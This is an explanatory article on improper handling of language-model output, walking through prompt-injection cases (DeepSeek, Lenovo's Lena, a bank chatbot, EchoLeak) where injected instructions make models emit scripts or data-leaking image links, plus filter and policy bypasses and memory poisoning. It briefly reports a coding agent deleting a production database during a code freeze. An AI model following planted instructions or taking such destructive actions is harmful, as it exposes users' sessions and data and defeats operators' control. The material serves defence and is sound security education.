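# Improper output handling of code written by language models

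## How text from a language model comes to act as code

Improper output handling is a security flaw in software built around large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and coding assistants. A language model by itself only returns text. The flaw arises when an application passes that text to another program, such as a web browser, a database or a command line, without checking it well enough, and the other program carries out any instructions the text contains. The consequences range from a malfunctioning web page to an outsider running a program of their choice on a company's server. The standard description is *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling*, an entry in a list of the ten most serious risks in LLM applications. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation that publishes free guidance on software security, has released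 three editions of the list since 2023.

### From a prompt to an interpreter

When a customer types a question into a shop's customer-service chatbot, the application combines it with the developer's standing instructions, the earlier conversation and perhaps a few pages from the shop's help files. It sends this combined text, the prompt, to the model, which returns text called the model output. The application may show the output on a web page or send it as an email. If the customer asked about an order, the output may be a database query, which the application runs to look the order up. The output may also be a tool call, which is text in an agreed format that names one of the application's functions, such as "issue refund", and fills in the details. The application reads the name and runs the function. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*,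 place the model in a layer between the page the user sees and the services behind it. This layer turns plain language into queries, web requests, documents and commands.

Programs differ in what they do with text. A printer puts it on paper. An interpreter is a program that reads text and acts on it as instructions, and a browser, a database engine, a shell (the program behind a command line) and a Python runtime are all interpreters. The point in an application where text reaches an interpreter and can take effect is a sink. Here is a harmless line to try on both:

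`<script>document.title = "Lunch"</script>`

If an application copies `<script>document.title = "Lunch"</script>` unaltered into the source of a web page, the browser runs it as a small program and changes the title on the browser tab to "Lunch". The usual remedy is encoding, which rewrites special characters so that the interpreter treats them as plain text. If the application replaces each opening angle bracket with `&lt;`, the browser displays the line instead of running it. Sanitisation instead removes the active parts of a text, such as scripts, and keeps harmless ones, such as bold type.

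Injection is the general name for a flaw in which an interpreter executes text that someone supplied as data. For example, if a customer enters the line above as a surname and the tab's name changes on the next page, the site has an injection flaw.

### Why model output counts as untrusted

Web developers have long known not to trust what users type. Model output is also untrustworthy, although it looks safer because it comes from a component the developer chose. The output depends on the prompt, and other people write parts of the prompt. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type it to the model, which is direct injection, or hide it in a web page, email or other material the model reads, which is indirect injection. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian credit Perez and Ribeiro with the first demonstration of direct injection, in which a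 line telling the model to ignore its previous prompt overrode the developer's instructions. Greshake and colleagues then did the same with instructions planted in outside material.

Respan's *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from a company that sells security testing for AI agents, explains why a language model does not keep instructions and data apart. The developer's instructions, the user's message and the fetched documents all reach the model as one stream of tokens (the word fragments a model processes), and nothing enforces a boundary between them. A database, by contrast, can separate commands from values, and a browser can separate markup from text, provided the developer uses the right functions. Training can make a model less likely to follow a stray instruction, but it does not guarantee that the model won't.

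Anyone who can influence the prompt, or any document the model reads, can therefore influence the output. OWASP compares this to giving users "indirect access to additional functionality", and gives the example of a website summariser. A user asks it to summarise an article that contains an instruction to collect sensitive material from the user's conversation and encode it in the reply. Because the application does not filter the reply, the material reaches the attacker's server. The attacker had no access to the conversation and obtained the material through the summariser, which did. Security engineers call such a program a confused deputy because it has more rights than the person instructing it and uses them on that person's behalf.

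This can happen without an attacker. Suppose a beginner asks a chatbot how to set the title of a web page, and the chatbot correctly answers with a line of code. If the chat page does not encode the answer, the beginner's browser may run that line instead of displaying it. A model can also make a mistake. Asked for a command that deletes last month's temporary files, it may write one that deletes everything in the folder that holds them, and a shell will run that command as readily as the correct one.

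Cycode's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, a security vendor's guide, describes how a coding agent deleted a live production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. The guide mentions no intruder. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) quotes OWASP's 2026 edition on this pattern: "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". According to Invicti, which sells web-security scanners, the practitioners who voted on that edition ranked misinformation near the bottom of the list, but it ranked near the top in the record of actual incidents. This gap suggests that practitioners think more about attackers than about plain error, although the category covers every sort of false output, not only wrong commands.

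### OWASP's entry and its neighbours

OWASP defines improper output handling as "insufficient validation, sanitization, and handling" of a model's outputs before they pass to other components and systems. Validation here means comparing the text with what the application expects, for instance a date, or one of five permitted commands. The entry lists these consequences:

- cross-site scripting (XSS), in which an attacker's script runs in a user's browser as if it belonged to the site;
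- cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which a signed-in user's browser sends a request the user did not intend;
- server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which a server sends a request to an address the attacker cannot reach directly;
- privilege escalation, in which somebody gains rights they should not have;
- remote code execution (RCE), in which an outsider gets a program of their choice to run on someone else's machine.

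According to OWASP, the problem is worse when the model has more permissions than the application's users should have, when the application is open to indirect prompt injection, or when third-party extensions do not check their input.

The wording has hardly changed since the first list, where OWASP's *LLM02*, then called Insecure Output Handling, has the same definition and consequences and gives two examples: output that goes straight into a shell, and output that a browser interprets. For the 2025 edition, OWASP renamed the entry and added database queries, file paths, email templates and a scenario about code that a model writes for a software company. OWASP (2026) published the current edition on 3 August 2026, and the entry is now LLM10:2026. The table lists the identifiers in the three editions, as Respan matches them, for this flaw and the two that readers most easily confuse with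 it.

| 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM02 Insecure Output Handling | LLM05 Improper Output Handling | LLM10 Improper Output Handling |
| LLM09 Overreliance | LLM09 Misinformation | LLM07 Misinformation |
| LLM08 Excessive Agency | LLM06 Excessive Agency | LLM03 Excessive Agency |

An identifier without a year is therefore ambiguous. LLM05 now stands for data and model poisoning.

The drop from fifth place to tenth is the largest on the list, but it is easy to overinterpret. Earlier editions were based on a vote among practitioners. For 2026, the vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and a collection of 7,714 recorded incidents for one quarter. ReversingLabs reports that the project built classifiers to read the records and found 6,639 with enough detail to sort. Invicti attributes the drop to the other risks having become more urgent. This is plausible, but the ranking can't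 confirm it because it shows only that nine other risks scored higher.

The entry now also covers programs that automatically fetch images or other resources named in model output, which can send data to whoever owns the address. It also covers terminals and code editors that act on ANSI escape sequences, the control characters that move a cursor or change the colour of text. *Terminal DiLLMa*, a post on the security research blog Embrace The Red, describes how a model can emit these characters and so change the behaviour of the terminal that displays its answer, though many developers would not think of a terminal as an interpreter.

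OWASP distinguishes improper output handling from overreliance, which means depending too much on the accuracy or appropriateness of what a model writes. If the shop's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours in plain text and a customer drives to a closed shop, the customer has relied on a false statement, but no interpreter was involved. In the lunch example, everything in the answer is true, but the page still mishandles it. The two problems overlap when models write commands, because a wrong command that runs unchecked is an example of both.

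Excessive agency concerns what a system can do. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* gives the 2026 definition as a vulnerability that allows unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated output to lead to damaging actions. The causes of excessive agency are too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. Respan gives the example of an extension that only needs to read a mailbox but can also send mail from it.

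One of OWASP's scenarios for output handling shows the difference between the two flaws. A chat feature lets users query a database in ordinary language. A user asks for a query that deletes every table, the model writes it, and the application runs it unchecked, which is improper output handling. The database account also has permission to delete tables, which a lookup feature never needs, and that is excessive agency. Fixing either flaw would prevent the deletion.

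OWASP has a separate risk list for agents, which are models with tools they can call, memory they keep between sessions and some freedom to take several steps alone. Cycode dates the list to 9 December 2025. Its fifth entry, ASI05, is Unexpected Code Execution. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes this entry as covering agents that generate or execute unsafe code or commands "without proper isolation or review". Isolation usually means a sandbox, an environment that limits what running code can read, change or contact, so a missing sandbox is part of the flaw under this definition. OWASP's older list applies while the model is a component inside an application, and the newer one applies once the model acts by itself. Respan points out that many real incidents fall on the boundary between the two.

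The other common reference is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of weakness types that the American non-profit MITRE maintains. Each CWE number identifies a type of mistake, unlike a CVE number, which identifies a known vulnerability in a particular product. MITRE's *CWE-1426*, Improper Validation of Generative AI Output, describes a product that uses a generative component "whose behaviors and outputs cannot be directly controlled" and does not adequately check that the outputs fit its security, content or privacy policy. This is broader than OWASP's entry because it includes outputs that no interpreter acts on, such as an insulting reply that breaks a content policy. A working group wrote the entry in June and July 2024 and chose to publish quickly and refine it later. MITRE still discourages analysts from assigning the number to real vulnerabilities, and asks them to look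 first for an older entry that describes the underlying weakness.

### Software that runs the text, and people who do

Model output reaches an interpreter when an application renders or runs it automatically, or when a person asks for a script and runs it. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body that publishes advice for the public, warns organisations about output that their software turns into web pages, queries and commands, and warns individuals about pasting output into terminals and administration consoles.

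Who can fix the problem depends on whether an application handles the output automatically or a person runs it. When an application displays model output, its developer can protect every user by encoding the output at the sink. Encoding doesn't help a person who has asked for a script to run, and the only check may be that person's reading of it. The script usually runs with all of that person's rights. OWASP's definition fits the automatic setting better, because a person is not a downstream component. The 2025 entry covers the human setting mainly in a scenario about a software company, where OWASP warns that generated code may contain flaws such as SQL injection and that a model may name a software package that does not exist. If somebody has published malware under the invented name, a developer who installs the package gets the malware. According to Respan, the 2026 edition also counts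 insecure code from assistants as the same failure at a different point in the pipeline.

Coding agents fall in between. The agent writes a command and runs it after the person clicks "approve". Whether that counts as human review depends on whether the person still reads each command carefully after approving dozens of them.

### Is this only old-fashioned injection?

A web developer from twenty years ago would recognise most of the above, and some engineers object that improper output handling needs no new name. The best evidence for their view comes from MITRE, which notes that many real vulnerabilities classed as prompt injection look like typical injection, except that the dangerous text comes from model output instead of directly from the adversary. MITRE compares them to second-order SQL injection, an old attack in which a program stores harmless-looking text and later puts it into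 a query elsewhere in its code. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of web security, likewise matches improper output handling to two weaknesses that predate language models: failure to encode output and unsafe unpacking of untrusted data.

In Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian's analysis, the model usually opens another path to an existing vulnerability rather than creating a new one. Some familiar defences fail to block this path. A filter that searches user input for database commands finds none in the sentence "Dump all the contents of the users table", yet a model can turn the sentence into a working query. The path is also less predictable. When the researchers tested one type of attack on seven models, susceptibility varied substantially, so a developer who replaces one model with another may change how exposed the application is, even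 if its code stays the same.

The objectors are right about the repair for a chat page, because encoding at the sink works wherever the text came from. Their case is weaker where the application has asked the model for a query or a program, and Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian leave the injection of general program code out of their study. The classic defences against injection keep a user's data apart from instructions that a trusted developer wrote. When the model has written the instructions too, there is no trusted part left to protect. The application then has a well-formed program and must decide whether this user is allowed to do what it does, which is much harder than checking for stray angle brackets. MITRE's first piece of advice is therefore to run the component that produces the output without privileges, since nobody can trust that output.

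## Cross-site scripting: when a browser runs what the model wrote

Chatbots usually appear on web pages, so a browser is often the first interpreter that model output reaches. A script in that output can do a lot of damage because browsers give it the same broad permissions as the page's own scripts.

### The same-origin rule

Browsers keep websites apart with the same-origin policy. An origin is the combination of a protocol (such as https), a host name and a port number, and a script can normally read only the pages and stored data that share the origin of the page it runs in. If someone has their bank open in one tab and a recipe site in another, a script on the recipe site can't read their bank balance.

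Under the policy, a browser gives every script the origin of the page that contains it, whoever wrote it, so a stranger's script inside the bank's page has the same access as the bank's own code. The script can read whatever the page displays and send requests to the bank, and the browser attaches the customer's login to those requests.

A site usually recognises a signed-in user by a session token, a long random string that it issues at login and the browser keeps in a cookie or in local storage. Anyone who copies the token can often use the account from another machine without a password. A site can stop scripts from copying a token kept in a cookie by marking the cookie HttpOnly, but a script can still fill in forms and send requests while the page stays open.

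### From a prompt to a running script

Suppose a canteen's website has a chatbot that reads visitors' reviews to answer questions about the menu. In one review, a visitor tells the chatbot to end every answer with a certain line of HTML, the language of web pages. When a customer asks about today's soup, the model receives the review along with the question and returns a sentence about soup followed by the line of HTML.

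The chat page then converts the reply to HTML for display, because models often write in Markdown, a light notation in which two asterisks on each side make a word bold. Many converters leave any HTML already in the text unchanged. When the application inserts the result into the page, the browser runs the script with the canteen's origin. That insertion is the sink, the step the developer can control.

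In this harmless reply, the visitor's HTML is the line from earlier that renames the browser tab:

`The soup is <b>hot</b>. <script>document.title = "Lunch"</script>`

The application can put it into the page raw, encoded or sanitised.

| Treatment | What goes into the page | What the customer sees |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | `The soup is <b>hot</b>. <script>document.title = "Lunch"</script>` | The sentence with "hot" in bold. The name on the browser tab changes to "Lunch". |
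| Encoded | `The soup is &lt;b&gt;hot&lt;/b&gt;. &lt;script&gt;document.title = "Lunch"&lt;/script&gt;` | The whole reply as plain text, with every tag visible. The tab keeps its name. |
| Sanitised | `The soup is <b>hot</b>.` | The sentence with "hot" in bold. The tab keeps its name. |

The sanitised version would suit the canteen but not a chatbot that teaches programming, because the script that the sanitiser deletes may be the answer to the user's question. The programming chatbot's page has to encode the code samples and sanitise the rest.

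### Reflected, stored and DOM-based scripts

XSS has three forms, including reflected and stored. In reflected XSS, the script comes back in the immediate response to a request, as when a chat page displays a model's reply without escaping it. In stored XSS, the application saves the text first. For example, if an analyst asks an assistant for a weekly report and the application saves it, a script in the report runs in the browser of every colleague who opens it.

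The third form is named after the document object model (DOM), the browser's working copy of a page. In this form, the page's own JavaScript inserts the text into the DOM after the page has loaded. Browsers don't run an ordinary script element inserted through the most common insertion function, but they do run code in other elements, such as an image with code set to run when the image loads. A developer who tests only with a script element may wrongly conclude that the page is safe.

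LobeChat, an open-source chat application, had a flaw of this kind. According to Exploit Intel's *CVE-2025-59417*, it displayed certain parts of a reply as drawings in SVG, a text-based image format that can contain scripts. The page inserted the drawing with `dangerouslySetInnerHTML`, so any script in it ran. Version 1.129.4 fixed this, but GCVE's *CVE-2026-23733* (2026) describes another XSS flaw in the same application, in the component that draws diagrams. An attacker could use either flaw to run programs on the user's machine, in the diagram case through a bridge that the application provides between the page and the operating system.

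The forms overlap. Many chat pages insert each reply with JavaScript, so one reply can be both reflected and DOM-based. The stored form is the most worrying because the script can reach people who never used the chatbot.

### What DeepSeek's chat page ran in 2024

Security researcher Johann Rehberger tried DeepSeek-R1-Lite about two weeks after the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek released it. His account, Embrace The Red's *DeepSeek AI*, starts with him asking the model for a bulleted list of well-known XSS test strings, without typing any code himself. The chat page ran part of the model's list instead of displaying it. One of the places where this worked was an iframe, the HTML element that embeds one page inside another.

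So far Rehberger had attacked only himself. To attack someone else, he needed text that a victim would give to the model, and an uploaded document could carry it because DeepSeek accepted them. He wrote a text file that asked the model to decode a string and return only the result. The string was a script in Base64, which represents any data as ordinary letters, digits and a few symbols. He encoded the script because filters and models often reject an obvious one. When the page rendered the decoded reply, the script displayed the cookies and the session token from local storage. Anyone with the token could take over the account. Rehberger left out the step that would have sent it to another server.

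He found no channel for security reports, so he used the app's contact form. DeepSeek fixed the flaw a day later, though he does not describe the fix in his post. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian class the case as reflected XSS. The case is also a good reason not to rely on filtering what users submit, because the uploaded file contained no recognisable script until the model decoded it.

### From the attacker's own chat to other people's browsers

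Lenovo's customer chatbot, Lena, ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (Cybernews, 2025) describes a 400-character prompt that began with a question about a laptop's specifications, followed by instructions to answer in HTML that included an image from a nonexistent address. When the image failed to load, an instruction attached to it made the browser send its cookies to the Cybernews researchers' server.

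Lenovo's server saved the reply in the conversation history. If the customer then asked for a human, a support agent opened the conversation, and the script ran again and sent the agent's cookies too. With those cookies, an attacker could have accessed the support platform as the agent and perhaps read other customers' chats. Cybernews says the flaw might also have let an attacker run system commands and move to other machines on the network. Its researchers attempted neither, and a script in an agent's browser does not by itself run commands on a server, so this claim is speculative. Lenovo confirmed the XSS flaw and said it had fixed it.

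A bank's chatbot had a similar flaw in the summer of 2026. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes how the firm tested the chatbot of its own business bank, which it does not name. The chatbot could add payees, and when a tester entered an image tag as a payee's name, the reply contained a broken image, which showed that the page was rendering HTML. A filter blocked the best-known way to attach a script to an image but missed a less common one, and the first script ran within two minutes.

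The firm then looked for ways to reach another customer. It hid instructions as white text in a PDF invoice, which worked. It also put instructions in the reference lines of two one-cent transfers. European transfers limit a reference to 140 characters and forbid angle brackets, so a reference could hardly carry a script into an ordinary web page. The testers wrote the forbidden characters as abbreviations in parentheses, and the model turned them back into characters when it listed the month's transactions. A check on the stored references would have found no HTML. In the recorded demonstration, the testers repeated some instructions in the chat prompt, so they did not fully prove that an innocent question about transactions is enough to trigger the attack.

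The bank initially classified the flaw as affecting only the user who triggered it. It received further explanation and deployed a fix two days after the report. The replies now seem to be entirely HTML-encoded.

The bank's first judgement is an easy mistake to make, because a script in a user's own chat looks harmless until another feature delivers it to someone else. Quarkslab's *From prompt to pwned* describes an authorised attack on a customer's live system, where each conversation had a predictable web address and the server did not check who requested it. The testers could send an address to an administrator, whose browser would load the conversation and run the script. The session cookie lacked the HttpOnly flag, so the script could read it, and one click by an administrator was enough to give the testers control of the whole platform.

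Researchers found all of these flaws, and no victims are mentioned in the reports. Attacks could still have gone unnoticed, because someone using a stolen session looks like the signed-in user to the site.

### Leaks that need no script

An image can leak data from a page without any script. To display an image, a browser sends a request to the address given in the page. In Markdown, `![soup](pictures.example/soup.png)` displays a picture of soup. If an attacker's instructions make the model add a summary of the user's emails to the end of the address, the browser sends the summary to the server with its request. Microsoft (2025), describing its own defences, notes that the data can also be placed in the server's name. A link leaks data in the same way, but only if the user clicks on it.

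EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) is a well-documented example. It affected Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Outlook, Teams and the Office programs. Aim Labs, a security research team, built a working demonstration in January 2025 and reported it privately. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, trace the attack from an outsider's email to an employee. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, Copilot retrieves the email along with internal material, and instructions in the email make it write an image address that contains internal data. The attack had to pass three defences:

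- A classifier searched incoming text for injected instructions. The email read like an ordinary request to a human colleague, and the classifier missed it.
- An output filter removed outside links and images from Copilot's replies. It recognised the usual Markdown form but missed the reference form, in which `![soup][photo]` stands in the text and the address follows on a line of its own.
- A Content Security Policy, a list of permitted sources that a site sends to the browser with the page, blocked images from unknown domains. The list included a Microsoft Teams domain with a preview service that would fetch any address it received. The browser sent its request to Teams, and Teams passed the data on to the attacker's server.

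Willison (2025) describes the Teams address as an open redirect, which sends the browser itself to another site. Reddy and Gujral's version is more plausible, because browsers also apply the policy to a redirect's destination.

They call the attack zero-click because the victim doesn't have to click on anything, but the victim does have to use Copilot. SC Media points out that in Aim's video the user asks about a subject that the email mentions.

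Microsoft's record, reproduced in GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), describes an "Ai command injection" that lets an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. Microsoft filed it under CWE-74, the general category for injection, whose full name refers to special elements in output that a downstream component uses. It rated the severity 9.3 out of 10. The National Vulnerability Database, run by the American standards institute NIST, gave 7.5 because its analysts counted no effect beyond the vulnerable component and none on the integrity of data. Because the flaw was in a hosted service, Microsoft repaired it on its own servers in May 2025, and customers had nothing to install. The American cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw that June.

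EchoLeak was a researchers' demonstration, and its image technique was not new. The reading list in OWASP's 2025 entry already included an article about the same leak in ChatGPT. Reddy and Gujral therefore overstate the case when they present EchoLeak as the first known prompt injection to cause concrete data theft in a production system. Reports of such attacks have continued, and Willison's collection of posts about data theft through chatbots has grown to 45 and runs into 2026. The security vendor Checkmarx reports Markdown leaks in Microsoft Copilot Chat and Google Gemini, and suspects, without showing it, that most AI agents have them.

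### Encoding for the exact place

The first defence is to encode the model's text for the place where it will appear. In the body of a page, an opening angle bracket is dangerous. Inside an attribute, the part of a tag that holds a setting such as an image's description, a quotation mark is enough to end the value and start a new instruction. In the table, TEXT stands for the model's words.

| Place in the page | Example | Characters that can break out | Suitable encoding |
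|---|---|---|---|
| HTML body | `<p>TEXT</p>` | Opening angle bracket | `&lt;` |
| HTML attribute | `<img alt="TEXT">` | Quotation mark | `&quot;` |
| JavaScript string | `let dish = "TEXT"` | Quotation mark, backslash, line break | `\u0022` for a quotation mark |
| Part of a URL | `<a href="/menu?dish=TEXT">` | Ampersand, hash sign | `%26` and `%23` |

The encodings are not interchangeable. For example, browsers do not turn `&quot;` back into a quotation mark inside a script, so HTML encoding there garbles the text. It also leaves backslashes unchanged.

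AnythingLLM is a program for chatting with one's own documents. Its Markdown converter copied an image's description into an attribute on the page without encoding it, according to *CVE-2026-41318*, a record from CERT.hr, the Croatian computer emergency team.

Encoding does not make text safe to use as the whole address of a link. Some addresses start with a prefix that makes the browser run the rest as a script, and they may contain no characters that encoding would change. The application has to check the prefix and accept only those it expects, such as http and https.

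### Sanitising at the last step

Encoding also removes all formatting, so chat pages that want bold type or tables use a sanitiser, which keeps only the elements and attributes on an approved list. The sanitiser has to run after every other change to the text. Open WebUI, a widely used interface for self-hosted models, cleaned one field before converting its Markdown to HTML. Fluid Attacks' *Server side cross-site scripting In open-webui* describes how a Markdown link with a script in its address passed the cleaning step unchanged because it contained no angle brackets. The Markdown converter then turned it into a live link. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-44721* (2026), only someone with permission to set up models could write that text, so it was not model output, but a language model can write the same link.

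A sanitiser also protects only where developers remember to call it. AnythingLLM's developers called one everywhere they displayed converted Markdown, except in chart captions. The model writes those captions, so an instruction hidden in a shared document could make it put a script in one. OSV's *CVE-2026-41318* (2026) reports that the script would run in the browser of every other user who opened the conversation, and that version 1.12.1 fixed the flaw.

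Developers can also easily forget to encode error messages. Open WebUI uses the KaTeX library to display mathematics, and OSV's *CVE-2026-70492* (2026) describes a formula that made the library run out of memory for nested steps instead of reporting a normal error. The page then displayed the failed formula without encoding it. According to OSV, an attacker could steal the viewer's session token and, if the viewer was an administrator, take over that account. Version 0.11.0 fixed the flaw in August 2026.

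Even a correctly placed sanitiser usually lets ordinary images and links through, because they contain no code. It therefore does little to prevent leaks like EchoLeak unless the developer also restricts which addresses those images and links can point to.

### Content Security Policy as a backstop

A strict Content Security Policy limits the damage when the other two defences fail. It can block scripts written directly into the page, allow only script files that the site has approved, and restrict where images come from. The bank's page had no policy to stop the testers from loading a script from their own server, and Quarkslab also blames its injection on the lack of a proper policy.

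The policy does not block requests to the domains it permits. EchoLeak went through a permitted domain that Microsoft owned, so a developer has to check what every permitted domain does with requests, which is hard for a company with hundreds of services. The usual rules also do not stop a user from following a link, so a link with private data in its address can still send that data out. The policy leaves unwanted HTML in the page, and some of it can do harm without a script, such as a false notice telling customers to phone a certain number.

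### Tables, links and previews

The simplest way to avoid these problems is to HTML-encode the entire reply and display it as plain text, without converting any Markdown. Scripts then do not run and images do not load, but tables appear as rows of vertical bars and hyphens, links can't be clicked, and a user who asked for a chart gets its source code. A bank might accept that, but most chat products compete partly on how well they display answers. Each feature they add, such as diagrams, formulas or drawings, requires another converter that can have the flaws described above.

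A workable compromise is to convert Markdown but encode any HTML in the reply, sanitise the result, and load images only from the site's own servers. Links can stay if the page shows the full destination before the browser opens it, although users may not notice private data in a long address. Microsoft prefers such rules, which block a known leak whatever the model writes, to classifiers that only make an attack less likely. It reports blocking a Markdown-image leak that Rehberger had found and stopping Copilot from producing certain untrusted links.

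Previews of generated web pages are harder to secure because the user wants the code to run. Developers usually put the preview in an iframe with the sandbox setting, which gives it a separate origin so that it can't read the chat page's data. They can then permit scripts inside the frame. Corgea's *Open WebUI has stored XSS via the HTML renedering view* describes a preview that permitted scripts and also let the frame keep the chat page's origin. Each permission has its uses, but together they allowed a script in the preview to read the session token and act as the user. Without the second permission, the script could not have reached the chat page, but it could still have sent out anything the model had written into the preview. A preview therefore needs a policy on outgoing requests as well.

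## Forged requests and unauthorised access

When a customer of an online shop clicks "cancel order", the browser sends the shop's server a request that identifies the order. Before acting, the server should check that the customer meant to send the request and has the right to cancel that order. Applications built around language models can fail at either check, and so can ordinary web applications written by a model.

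### How a forged request works

Cross-site request forgery (CSRF) exploits the fact that a browser attaches a site's cookies to requests sent to that site, even when another site's page started the request, unless something restricts the cookie. Suppose a customer is signed in to a canteen's website and opens a recipe site in another tab. The recipe page contains a hidden form for cancelling Friday's lunch and a script that submits it to the canteen's site. The browser includes the canteen's cookie with the request, so the canteen's server recognises the customer's session and cancels the lunch.

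The same-origin policy allows the recipe page to send the form. It stops the page from reading the canteen's reply, but the attacker does not need the reply. The attack works only if the browser attaches the user's login automatically, the request changes something, the attacker can predict the request's contents, and the server does not check whether the user meant to send it.

The classic defence is an anti-forgery token, a long random value that the server puts into each of its forms. The server rejects any submission without the right value. The recipe page can't read the canteen's pages, so it can't copy the token. A newer defence is the SameSite setting on a cookie. With `SameSite=Strict`, the browser leaves the cookie off every request that another site starts. With `SameSite=Lax`, the browser still sends the cookie when the user follows a link, so that people stay signed in when they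 arrive from a search engine. Chrome applies Lax if the site doesn't specify a setting, but not every browser does.

### When the chat page sends the request

Model output can make a user's browser send a request that the user did not intend. Suppose an attacker plants a review that makes a canteen's chatbot end its reply with an image whose address is the one the canteen's site uses to cancel an order. When the browser requests that address to load the image, the server cancels the order.

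SameSite cookies don't help here, because the request goes from the canteen's page to the canteen's server and so isn't cross-site. Loading images only from the site's own servers prevents most leaks through image addresses, but it doesn't help here either, because the address belongs to the site.

An image can trigger only a GET request, the type that browsers use to fetch pages and pictures. If the canteen accepts cancellations only by POST, the type that browsers normally use to submit forms that change something, the image cannot cancel anything. A script running in the page can send a POST request, and it can read the anti-forgery token first, because the token is on a page of the same origin. A cross-site scripting flaw therefore also removes most of a site's protection against forged requests. The site can still protect its most serious actions, such as changing an email address, by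 requiring users to re-enter their password, which the script does not have.

### Generated applications that omit the token

A language model can also contribute to CSRF by writing a web application that never checks for a token. Attackers can then use a standard CSRF attack against the application, even if no model is running.

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Secure LLM Code*, asked five coding assistants for a small website with registration, login and a page for signed-in users. When the prompt did not mention security, only GitHub Copilot with Claude Sonnet 4.6 added CSRF protection; Copilot with Sonnet 4.5, Cursor, OpenAI Codex and Google Antigravity left it out. Still only one assistant added it when the prompt asked for a "secure" system. When the researchers added a summary of NIST's guidelines on authentication, which did not mention CSRF by name, Cursor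 and Codex added the protection too. Antigravity and Copilot with Sonnet 4.5 still omitted it after the researchers told them to review their own code against the guidelines.

The researchers then built a malicious form and confirmed that it could force requests through in several of the applications. In their test plan, the form targets a page for changing passwords, but none of the prompts asked for such a page, so it is hard to tell how many applications the test fits. Some of the unprotected applications also set their cookies to Lax, which blocks most forged forms. Omitting the tokens is a real fault, but an attacker could probably exploit only some of the sites that lack them.

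Dora, Lunkad and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Risks of LLM-Generated Web Application Code*, found the same proportion more than a year earlier. They asked five chat models for the login system of an online shop, with prompts that did request security, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet added tokens. The two studies used different tasks and programming languages, so comparing them can't show whether assistants have improved.

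Tenzai, a company with its own automated hacking agent, had five coding agents build three applications each. The abstract of a talk on the test at AppSec Day Israel (2026) reports that all fifteen applications lacked CSRF protection, although none had an exploitable SQL injection or XSS flaw. The speakers explain that agents do well where their tools have a standard protection built in, but rarely add a control that nobody requested. This fits the other two studies. A developer who asks for a login page would notice a missing password field but could easily miss a missing token, because the page passes ordinary tests without one.

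### Writing to an assistant's memory

Many assistants keep notes about a user's preferences and projects and add them to later prompts. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe how a forged request could write a false note. A user who is signed in to an assistant visits a malicious page, which makes the browser send the assistant's server a request to save a new note, with no visible sign to the user. The note lists the attacker's account as the institution's verified payment wallet. When the user asks in a later session where to send a payment, the application includes the note in the prompt, and the model gives the user the attacker's address.

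An ordinary forged request usually does its damage when the server carries it out. A false memory may do nothing for weeks and then affect a conversation that seems unrelated to the malicious page, so the user is unlikely to trace it. It also need not contain an instruction, so a filter that looks for commands such as "ignore your previous instructions" would miss a plausible statement about a wallet.

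Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian constructed this scenario by analogy with known attacks and did not test it. However, LayerX, a browser security company, had already announced in October 2025 that it could use a forged request to plant hidden instructions in ChatGPT's memory. The user only had to be signed in and click a link to a malicious page. According to LayerX, the flaw affected ChatGPT users in any browser, and the planted instructions stayed with the account when the user moved from a home computer to one at work.

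LayerX illustrated the result with a programmer who asks ChatGPT for a script. Because of the planted instructions, the script contained an extra line that fetched code from an outside server. LayerX describes this as remote code execution, but no code runs until the programmer runs the script. The Hacker News' *New ChatGPT Atlas Browser* (2025) repeats the company's claim that such attacks worked "without tripping meaningful safeguards". In LayerX's own example, however, ChatGPT attached a warning to the script, though it was easy to miss, and the company concedes that ChatGPT might block other attempts.

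LayerX reported the flaw to OpenAI and withheld the technical details, so its account does not show how the request passed ChatGPT's checks. LayerX also warned that users of Atlas, OpenAI's browser, were up to 90% more exposed. That figure comes from a phishing test in which Atlas stopped 6 of 103 malicious pages and Chrome and Edge each stopped about half. The test measured how easily a user reaches a malicious page, not whether ChatGPT's server accepts a forged request.

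An attacker can also plant a false memory without forging a request. In an example from *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026), a study of such attacks on agents, a web page contains an instruction to remember that the user prefers to skip two-factor verification. An agent reads the page and saves this as a preference, and later sessions skip the second check. An anti-forgery token would not prevent this, because the agent saves the note in the normal way. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian therefore recommend that, in addition to using a token, the application ask the user to confirm important entries, record where each entry came from, and never let a stored note decide a payment or override a safety rule.

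### Server-side request forgery and the confused deputy

In server-side request forgery (SSRF), the attacker makes a server send the forged request. A company's server can usually reach databases, administration pages and other internal services that nobody can reach from the internet. Some of those services don't require a password, because their developers assumed that any request reaching them must come from a trusted machine. An attacker who can choose which address the server contacts can exploit that assumption.

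A language model makes this attack possible when the application gives it a tool for fetching web addresses. A visitor can't contact the internal service but can ask the assistant to do it, and the assistant's request comes from inside the network. The assistant is then a confused deputy, like the browser in a CSRF attack, which holds the login cookie that the malicious page lacks. The assistant may have no password, but its position on the network gives it access. In both cases, the program that receives the request can recognise the deputy's rights but not who is behind the request.

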